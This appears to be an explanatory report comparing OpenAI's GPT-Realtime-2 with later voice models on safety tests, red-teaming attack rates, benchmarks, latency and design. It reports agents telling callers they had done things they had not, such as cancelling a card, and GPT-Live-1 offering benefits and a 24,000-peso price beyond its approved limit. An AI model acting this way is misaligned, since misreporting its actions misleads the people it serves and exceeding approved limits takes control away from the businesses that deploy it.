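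The second test, *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), moved the rule into the tools. Fourteen systems, including GPT-Realtime-2 and GPT-Realtime-2.1, answered calls about electricity bills. The software refused to open an account until the caller's details matched, and it didn't show the agent which detail was wrong. The agents complied with the restriction in 99.0% of calls. The two tests aren't a controlled comparison, because the tasks differed and an agent that never managed to verify anyone could also pass the second. Withholding a record does prevent the agent from leaking it, though the agent could still invent one.

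### No sign of a system card

*Model Drop* reported that OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-Realtime-2, a document describing the model's risks and the results of its safety tests. It also reported that the model's classification "stays at Medium" under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's system for rating severe risks.

There is no sign of the system card or "Medium" rating that the newsletter *Model Drop* reports. The newsletter doesn't link to a card, and neither OpenAI's launch post nor Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, which names OpenAI as the publisher, mentions one. The model's absence from *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's hub for system cards, proves little, because in late November 2026 the hub displayed only the newest entries. *Model Drop* is wrong to present GPT-Realtime-2 as the first OpenAI release that developers could connect directly to a phone line, since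 OpenAI had made that possible in August 2025. Given this error and the lack of supporting evidence, developers shouldn't rely on the "Medium" rating.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers two later voice models, includes safety information that outsiders don't have for GPT-Realtime-2. It gives safety scores for difficult requests, both synthetic and from real voice conversations. It also describes red teaming, in which people deliberately tried to make the models misbehave while the surrounding safeguards were switched off. OpenAI concluded that neither model, without help from another model, could plausibly count as "High" risk in any of the framework's categories, and the card doesn't use the word "Medium".

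### Alibaba's safety tests

The most detailed published safety scores for GPT-Realtime-2 come from a competitor, Alibaba. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* compares GPT-Realtime-2 with Alibaba's own new voice model. GPT-Realtime-2 apparently ran at low reasoning effort, the default, and answered in text.

Five people tried to get unsafe answers from each model, adapting their approach to its replies. Each person held one conversation in each of ten risk categories, for a total of 50 per model. According to an automatic judge, GPT-Realtime-2 passed 48 conversations (96%) and Alibaba's model passed 46 (92%). This difference is small enough that the two may be equally safe.

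Alibaba's model did better on most of the larger automated tests. The names in the first column are the paper's own.

| Test | What the score measures | GPT-Realtime-2 | Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluQA | Answers without invented facts, 450 Chinese questions | 63.33% | 71.33% |
| TruthfulQA | The same, 790 questions | 83.92% | 82.28% |
| DNA | Safe answers to 939 "Do-Not-Answer" prompts | 88.60% | 94.99% |
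| CDNA | Safe answers to 2,726 Chinese prompts of this kind | 81.62% | 90.57% |
| Multi-zh Attack | Successful attacks in 200 Chinese conversations (lower is better) | 42.00% | 26.00% |
| Multi-en Attack | Successful attacks in 200 English conversations (lower is better) | 30.00% | 23.50% |
| Boundary | Replies consistent with what the agent can do, out of 619 | 94.18% | 96.77% |

The differences on TruthfulQA and the English attacks are small enough to be chance. Those on DNA, CDNA and the Chinese attacks are not.

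GPT-Realtime-2 resisted almost all the human testers but failed in 60 of the 200 prepared English attack conversations and 84 of the Chinese ones. Alibaba doesn't explain the difference. The prepared attacks may have been harder to resist than any the five testers came up with, or the judges may have applied different standards.

Alibaba also sorted the safety cases into ten categories. GPT-Realtime-2 scored lower in nine of them.

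| Kind of risk | GPT-Realtime-2 | Alibaba's model | Alibaba's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependency, or treating the AI as a person | 71.64% | 86.57% | 14.93 |
| Hate and abuse | 79.24% | 93.43% | 14.19 |
| False or misleading claims | 71.90% | 83.67% | 11.77 |
| Mental health crises | 74.72% | 85.66% | 10.94 |
| Fraud and manipulation | 81.97% | 92.68% | 10.71 |
| Help with illegal acts | 87.79% | 95.15% | 7.36 |
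| Private or sensitive information | 87.45% | 92.68% | 5.23 |
| Bias and discrimination | 84.35% | 89.57% | 5.22 |
| Violence and injury | 81.36% | 84.75% | 3.39 |
| Adult content | 91.89% | 90.99% | −0.90 |

Language may explain part of this. If the categories combine the DNA and CDNA prompts with the two sets of attacks, more than two-thirds of the cases are in Chinese, where GPT-Realtime-2 did worse. An English-only version of the table would be more useful to an English-speaking business, but Alibaba hasn't published one.

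Alibaba also had an interest in the outcome. It wrote the attack conversations and the Boundary test and chose which public tests to include, but it did publish the human test, which its own model narrowly lost. The scores are reasonable evidence that GPT-Realtime-2 can give unsafe answers at its default setting, especially in Chinese, but weaker evidence that Alibaba's model is safer in use.

Because the model answered in text, these tests also leave out the risks that come from a spoken reply.

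### Hearing distress without acting on it

A speech-to-speech model can detect that a caller who says "I'm fine" is crying, but this helps the caller only if it changes the model's response.

*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) tested GPT-Realtime-2. When asked, the model reliably recognized distress, fear and sarcasm in a speaker's voice. A text-only system given the same words detected neither distress nor fear in 20 attempts, so those cues must have come from the voice. But when GPT-Realtime-2 had to respond, the paper found that the emotion was "perceived but not acted on." In another test, an older-sounding voice read a script that seemed to come from a child. People heard the mature voice, but GPT-Realtime-2 guessed that the speaker was in early childhood. An agent that should treat children differently may therefore misjudge a speaker's age by relying on the words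 instead of the voice.

GPT-4o-Audio, an older OpenAI model, has a similar weakness. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on questions that are harmless from a calm adult but call for more care when the speaker is a child or is angry, such as how to use a power drill. The researchers reminded the model that the speaker's identity and delivery might matter, but it still answered every question in a child's voice as if an adult had asked it. It also gave direct answers to 91.3% of the questions in an angry voice, and never acknowledged the anger. When the researchers instead gave three text models a written description of the speaker, the best one adapted its answer about nine times in ten.

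*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested whether 28 systems, including GPT-Realtime-2.1, would act differently when only the speaker's delivery changed. Sarcasm was the hardest cue. On average, only four systems acted correctly on any given sarcastic recording, and 14 never did. Human players often erred too, getting both deliveries right in only about 30% of the scenarios they answered, though this comparison is rough because they were tested under different conditions.

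A developer who expects distressed callers should test how the agent responds to them, because an agent that can correctly answer "Does this person sound upset?" may not respond any differently to someone who does.

### Advice that a listener can't skim

Unlike a reader, a caller can't skip to the warning at the end of a long answer or go back over it, and will miss it if they interrupt or hang up first. This gives voice agents a reason to keep answers short, which may leave out something important.

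In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four companies' AI models with the story of someone who had hurt their head in a fight. They presented it 30 times to each model by voice, in writing and through an API. OpenAI's model told the person to seek medical care every time in writing, but only 21 times in the spoken version of the app.

The researchers argue that length alone doesn't explain the drop, because the app's typical spoken and written replies were about equally long (113 and 118 words). But some spoken replies had as few as 16 words, while every written reply had at least 95. Spoken replies that included the medical advice were typically 140 words long, and those that left it out were typically 26. Short replies may therefore account for more of the problem than the researchers suggest.

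The tests used GPT-5.6 Terra in the app and GPT audio-1.5 through the API, not GPT-Realtime-2. GPT audio-1.5, which is probably more closely related to GPT-Realtime-2, gave the medical advice all 30 times but never asked whether the person was safe.

The result still matters for GPT-Realtime-2 because OpenAI recommends one or two short sentences for direct answers. A developer who follows that advice should make an exception for emergencies and have the agent give the most urgent instruction first.

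### "I've cancelled the old one"

In Meyer and colleagues' first test, an agent told a bank customer that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but it had only ordered the new one. A website might have shown the customer that two cards were on the way, but on the phone they had to rely on what the agent told them.

Meyer and colleagues found at least 27 cases in which an agent's words didn't match its actions. In 14 of them, the agent had made no tool call that could support its claim. Ten of the 11 agents did this at least once. The researchers don't name the exception, so it could be GPT-Realtime-2. The cases made up only about 2% of the failures, but the researchers counted only explicit mismatches.

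Their second test shows how easily a caller can miss such an error. The simulated callers ended 2,072 calls believing they had got what they wanted, but the agent had failed the task in 1,122 of these (54.2%). The 54.2% combines all 14 systems, so the rate for GPT-Realtime-2 could be higher or lower. It can also include failures that involved no false claim, such as leaving out a required figure or breaking a rule the caller didn't know about. The callers were AI models, which may be easier to satisfy than someone worried about a bill.

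A company therefore can't rely on callers' reports at the end of a call and has to compare what the agent said with the company's records.

After each change, the dental practice's software could also text Pfister the appointment as it appears in the diary. The text has to come from the diary and not from the model, or it could repeat the same mistake. If it still shows Monday at 3:00, Pfister can call back before Thursday.

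## How does it compare with later models, including those that hand the thinking to another model?

OpenAI has since released two main alternatives to GPT-Realtime-2. GPT-Realtime-2.1, from July 2026, keeps the same design, in which one model listens, reasons, calls tools and speaks. GPT-Live-1 handles only the conversation. When a request needs reasoning or a tool, it passes the work to a separate text model, the backend, and speaks the result to the caller. OpenAI calls this handover "delegation".

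GPT-Live-1 is also full-duplex, so it can listen while it speaks. It decides many times a second whether to talk, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). It began to replace ChatGPT's older voice mode on July 8 and reached the API on September 10. A newer version, GPT-Live-1.1, came to ChatGPT in October, according to LLM Reference's *GPT-Live Models by OpenAI* (2026), and to the API in November. Most published tests, however, cover GPT-Live-1.

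### Moving an appointment with one model or two

Suppose Pfister asks the dental practice for a Tuesday appointment, then changes it to Thursday while the agent is checking the diary. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* uses a similar call to explain the new design to developers.

| What happens | GPT-Realtime-2 | GPT-Live-1 with a text model |
|---|---|---|
| Pfister asks for Tuesday. | The model calls `check_openings` itself. | GPT-Live-1 delegates the request, and the text model calls `check_openings`. |
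| The practice's software searches the diary. | The agent may give a preamble, then usually goes quiet. | GPT-Live-1 can keep talking, for example to ask for the spelling of the surname. |
| Pfister says, "Actually, Thursday." | The API stops any speech, waits for the end of the turn and starts a new response. | GPT-Live-1 hears the correction, even while speaking, and passes it on. |
| The Tuesday result arrives late. | The practice's software has to ignore it. | The practice's software has to ignore it. |
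| The Thursday result arrives. | The model tells Pfister. | The text model writes an answer, and GPT-Live-1 puts it into its own words. |

The practice's software runs the tools and checks permissions in both designs. To catch late results, OpenAI suggests numbering each version of a request. The Tuesday request would be version 1 and the Thursday request version 2, and the software would then drop any version 1 results. This keeps GPT-Live-1 from announcing an outdated opening, but it can't undo a booking. If the agent had already moved the appointment to Tuesday, the software would have to check for that before trying Thursday.

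Developers can let OpenAI run the text model or connect their own agent from any provider. With the first option, OpenAI's service passes the relevant parts of the conversation to the text model. With the second, the developer's software gets a notice that GPT-Live-1 is handing off a request, but the notice doesn't include the request itself. The software has to infer the request from the transcript, which may contain mistakes and may lag behind the notice. If the transcript so far reads only "Actually", the software has to wait for the rest or have the agent ask for clarification.

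### What each design gains and risks

GPT-Realtime-2 processes the caller's audio and decides what to do itself, whereas GPT-Live-1 leaves that decision to a backend that doesn't automatically receive any audio. GPT-Live-1 may detect pain in a patient's voice and respond gently, but the text model that decides whether to offer an emergency slot receives only text. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that makes calls and has to recognize a voicemail beep. One arrangement it suggests is to run a Realtime API session alongside GPT-Live-1 just to detect voicemail. GPT-Live-1 also doesn't accept images, so the developer has to send them to a backend that does.

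The main advantage of delegation is that a company can choose the backend model. OpenAI recommends starting with GPT-6 Luna and trying GPT-6 Sol for harder tasks. The company can change the text model without changing the voice its callers hear, whereas with GPT-Realtime-2 it has to wait for OpenAI to update the whole model. A business that already has a text agent can keep the agent's tools and most of its instructions.

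But it then has two sets of instructions to keep consistent. GPT-Live-1 needs the rules about manner, interruptions and when to delegate, and the backend needs the booking procedure. Privacy limits may belong in both. If the backend must get confirmation before booking but GPT-Live-1 doesn't pass on Pfister's "yes", the appointment won't move.

Talking while the backend works fills the silence, but it also lets the agent speak before it has the answer. Holding back the backend's result doesn't prevent this, since GPT-Live-1 can keep talking without it. A company that has to approve every sentence needs to check the audio itself before playing it, which adds delay.

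### GPT-Realtime-2.1

GPT-Realtime-2.1 costs the same per token as GPT-Realtime-2 and has the same knowledge cutoff. OpenAI announced improvements in recognising letters and digits, handling silence and noise, and responding to interruptions. Testers and developers had found problems in all three areas, but the announcement includes no scores for them.

Artificial Analysis has tested both models. These are its results as of late November 2026:

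| Test | Effort | GPT-Realtime-2 | GPT-Realtime-2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken logic puzzles | Minimal | 71.8% | 86.8% |
| | High | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| Conversational timing | Minimal | 96.1% | 92.7% |
| | High | 95.3% | 95.7% |
| Simple tasks with human callers | Minimal | 84.7% | 89.4% |
| | High | 89.8% | 91.5% |
| Time to first audio | Minimal | 1.12 s | 0.97 s |
| | High | 1.14 s | 1.21 s |

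The clearest gain is in reasoning at minimal effort, where failures fell from 282 to 132 out of 1,000 puzzles. At high effort, the two models are about equal. Developers who want the fastest replies no longer get weaker reasoning than gpt-realtime-1.5's.

The timing scores don't confirm the improvement with interruptions. At minimal effort, GPT-Realtime-2.1 scored 3.4 points lower, which is about 26 clips if Artificial Analysis uses all 770. That drop is probably too large to be chance. But the score also covers pauses, turn-taking and backchannels, so interruptions may have improved while something else got worse. None of these tests measures letters and digits separately.

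### OpenAI's tests of GPT-Live-1

In July, OpenAI compared GPT-Live-1 only with Advanced Voice Mode, the turn-based system it was replacing in ChatGPT. People had 5-to-10-minute conversations with each and strongly preferred GPT-Live-1.

OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), published with the API release, reports that GPT-Live-1 scores 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench. On Artificial Analysis's version of that test, however, GPT-Realtime-2.1 scores 95.7% at high effort, which leaves no room for a 30-point gain, and GPT-Live-1 scores 94.9% or 97.3%, depending on the backend.

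OpenAI and Artificial Analysis probably tested different situations. OpenAI's evaluations include background speech and asides to someone else, which Artificial Analysis leaves out. GPT-Realtime-2 had also done badly on Thinking Machines Lab's fuller version of the test. So the 30-point difference may be real, but it matters most to a business whose callers have other people or a television in the room.

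OpenAI also reported that GPT-Live-1 ranked first on Tau3, the latest family of Sierra's customer-service tests, with GPT-6 Astra at medium effort as its backend. The ranking reflects the combined performance of both models, and Astra is much newer than GPT-Realtime-2. The result doesn't show that two models work better than one, because OpenAI hasn't released a single voice model that reasons as well as Astra to compare with the pair.

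The language-learning company Speak gave OpenAI a more practical figure: in early evaluations, GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than Speak's earlier turn-based systems. Learners often pause to search for a word, so silence is a poor sign that they have finished speaking. The figure has the usual limits of one from a launch customer, and OpenAI doesn't specify which older models Speak had used.

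### A negotiation in Spanish

OpenAI puts GPT-Live-1's turn-taking delay at about 0.8 seconds, but the median wait for its reply in the freight company's study was 2.4 seconds. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* explains most of the difference by splitting that wait into four parts. In the study, a program played recordings of a trucker negotiating a price, in 77 calls to each of three systems.

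| Part of the wait | Median |
|---|---|
| Until OpenAI's service returns the text of the trucker's last word | 1,082 ms |
| From that word to the start of the answer, by GPT-Live-1's own timestamps | 800 ms |
| Further delay before the answer reaches the researchers' computer | 297 ms |
| From the computer to the listener | 171 ms |

(The medians don't add up exactly to the median wait, because each comes from a different response.)

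OpenAI's figure matches the second part. The first and third together took about 1.4 seconds and hardly varied, even in separate sessions with one-line instructions and no tools. Little of that time came from the network, so most of it was spent somewhere in OpenAI's service. The calls didn't go through a phone network, which would have added to the delay. The study didn't include GPT-Realtime-2, so it can't show which of the two models keeps callers waiting longer.

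GPT-Live-1 misheard 2.9% of sums of money, compared with about 13% for each of the two cascaded systems. One line contained the correction "eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred." In the calls where the agent's reply showed which amount it had understood, GPT-Live-1 was right 7 times out of 7, and the cascades were right once out of 12, usually because their speech recognition had dropped the "five hundred". GPT-Realtime-2 also works directly from the sound and might share this advantage, but the test used only one speaker, and nobody has run the same calls with GPT-Realtime-2.

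The study also shows that an agent that talks while a tool runs can make unapproved offers. The agent was supposed to get each price or extra benefit approved by a tool before mentioning it. In 65% of the responses that involved waiting for the tool's result, GPT-Live-1 started speaking before the result arrived. In 61 of its 77 calls, it offered at least one benefit that the tool had not recorded, compared with 16 and 20 calls for the cascades. Once, it offered 24,000 pesos, although the limit was 21,000 and the tool had rejected the amounts it submitted.

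The setup may partly explain these failures. The researchers gave GPT-Live-1 the same instructions as the cascades, without the separate delegation rules that OpenAI recommends, and paired it with GPT-4.1 mini, a small, old backend model. A better setup might reduce the problem, but a company that can't risk an unauthorized offer should test for it.

GPT-Live-1 was also slow to stop talking when the trucker interrupted. It took a median of 1.2 seconds, while the cascades took 0.3 and 0.9. Agora (2026), a company that sells live-audio technology, tested the ChatGPT app on a real phone and also found that GPT-Live took half a second longer to stop than the older voice modes, although it ignored background speech that they wrongly reacted to.

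### The standings in late November

When Artificial Analysis published its first overall index of speech-to-speech models on June 23, GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort ranked first with a score of 77.2. By late November it scored 73.6 and ranked tenth of 21 entries.

| Model and setting | Index | Logic puzzles | Customer service | Preference rating | Simple tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1, high | 89.1 | 99.5% | 82.8% | 1,053 | 92.9% |
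| Phonic 1, high | 87.1 | 98.9% | 79.9% | 1,010 | 92.3% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 86.9 | 98.5% | 71.6% | 1,053 | 94.8% |
| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra, medium | 83.2 | 90.1% | 74.5% | 1,013 | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, high | 82.6 | 97.7% | 68.6% | 960 | 89.1% |
| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Sol, low | 80.1 | 89.0% | 59.3% | 1,022 | 90.9% |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Max | 77.3 | 98.8% | 47.6% | 1,000 | 87.1% |
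| GPT-Realtime-2.1, high | 75.2 | 95.8% | 45.7% | 941 | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 74.5 | 91.7% | 30.1% | 1,083 | 93.2% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high | 73.6 | 96.6% | 39.8% | 908 | 89.8% |

GPT-Realtime-2 didn't get worse between June and November. The first index averaged its scores for logic puzzles, conversational timing and customer service, and those three scores haven't changed. Artificial Analysis changed the formula after it launched its Speech Agent Arena in August. The index no longer counts timing, one of the model's strengths. It now counts people's preferences, where the model does poorly, and the arena's simple tasks.

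The customer-service column appears to mix the two versions of τ-Voice, which aren't comparable. GPT-Realtime-2's 39.8% is from version 1.0, and GPT-Live-1's 74.5% is probably from version 2.0. GPT-Live-1's version 2.0 test also used extra instructions about delegation and a different caller setting.

The problem also affects the index. Artificial Analysis' *音声対話ベンチマークの方法論*, the Japanese edition of its methodology, lists version 2.0 as the index's customer-service test, but the published totals fit the scores in the table, including GPT-Realtime-2's old one. GPT-Live-1 with Astra leads GPT-Realtime-2 by 9.6 points, of which 8.7 come from the customer-service column and less than one from the other three components combined. GPT-Live-1 may well be much better at customer service, as OpenAI's own tests suggest, but the index is weak evidence of how much better.

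The column is more useful for comparing the two versions of GPT-Live-1, which ran under the same special conditions. Replacing Sol at low effort with Astra at medium effort raised the score from 59.3% to 74.5%, so when a voice model delegates, a company's choice of backend can matter as much as its choice of voice model.

A strong backend doesn't help with everything. Even with Astra, GPT-Live-1 fails 99 of the 1,000 logic puzzles, nearly three times as many as GPT-Realtime-2. Artificial Analysis hasn't explained the gap, but GPT-Live-1 may answer some puzzles itself when it should delegate them, or details may get lost when it does delegate.

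The arena tested all the models in the same way. The November ratings imply that people would choose GPT-Live-1 over GPT-Realtime-2 in about 65% of direct comparisons, but the two complete about the same share of simple tasks. GPT-Live-1 is hardly more popular than gpt-realtime-1.5, a turn-based model from February rated 1,000, so being able to listen and speak at once hasn't given it a clear advantage over that model in short calls.

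Some competitors are ahead of GPT-Realtime-2 regardless of which version of τ-Voice they were tested on. Grok Voice 3.0 solves more of the puzzles, completes more of the simple tasks, has a much higher preference rating and starts speaking in 0.81 seconds. Gemini 3.8 Live leads by 0.9 points on the index, which is too small a difference to mean much. People like it far better than GPT-Realtime-2, but it fails more than twice as many puzzles.

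### How long the models will remain available

OpenAI will shut down the original gpt-realtime and gpt-realtime-mini on January 20, 2027. It recommends GPT-Realtime-2.1 and its mini version as replacements, so it is still directing customers to the single-model design. Teams that found the original better at exact tool calls have only weeks left to rework their instructions or move elsewhere.

As of November 18, 2026, neither GPT-Realtime-2 nor gpt-realtime-1.5 was on OpenAI's retirement list. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster shutdown, so GPT-Realtime-2 should keep running until at least the middle of May 2027. OpenAI will retire GPT-5, the text model it compared GPT-Realtime-2 to at launch, on December 11, 2026.

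### Which design suits which use

OpenAI recommends GPT-Live for conversations that continue while a separate backend works, the Realtime API for speech, reasoning and tools in one session, and a cascaded system for control over every stage. The tests support some of these recommendations better than others.

GPT-Live-1 is the better supported choice for complicated customer service, especially if a company already has a good text agent. It can use a much stronger reasoning model than the one inside GPT-Realtime-2, and callers can add details during a slow search. The company should stop the agent from quoting prices or promising refunds before the backend has approved them. GPT-Live-1 also suits language lessons and other conversations with many pauses, though the evidence for this comes mostly from OpenAI and its customers.

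A single model makes more sense when the decision depends on the sound itself, as with the voicemail beep, or when an app needs to combine speech with pictures. It is also simpler to build because it needs only one set of instructions and no handover. The case for a single model is weaker for detecting distress, because GPT-Realtime-2 often recognized emotion without acting on it.

GPT-Realtime-2.1 is the better starting point for a new product with this design, because it costs the same per token and reasons much better at minimal effort. A company whose agent already works well on GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort has less to gain from switching, and would benefit from testing both models on its own calls first. One scheduling developer found the newer model even worse at exact tool calls, and Artificial Analysis measured a much higher cost for it on the logic puzzles.

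A bank that must approve the exact wording of an answer is still better off with a cascaded system. But it would need to take special care with spoken amounts, which the two cascades in the Spanish study often misheard.

The tests don't show whether the dental practice should choose GPT-Realtime-2.1 or GPT-Live-1. Both complete about nine in ten of the arena's simple tasks. People prefer talking to GPT-Live-1, but to use it the practice would have to maintain a second model and a second set of instructions.
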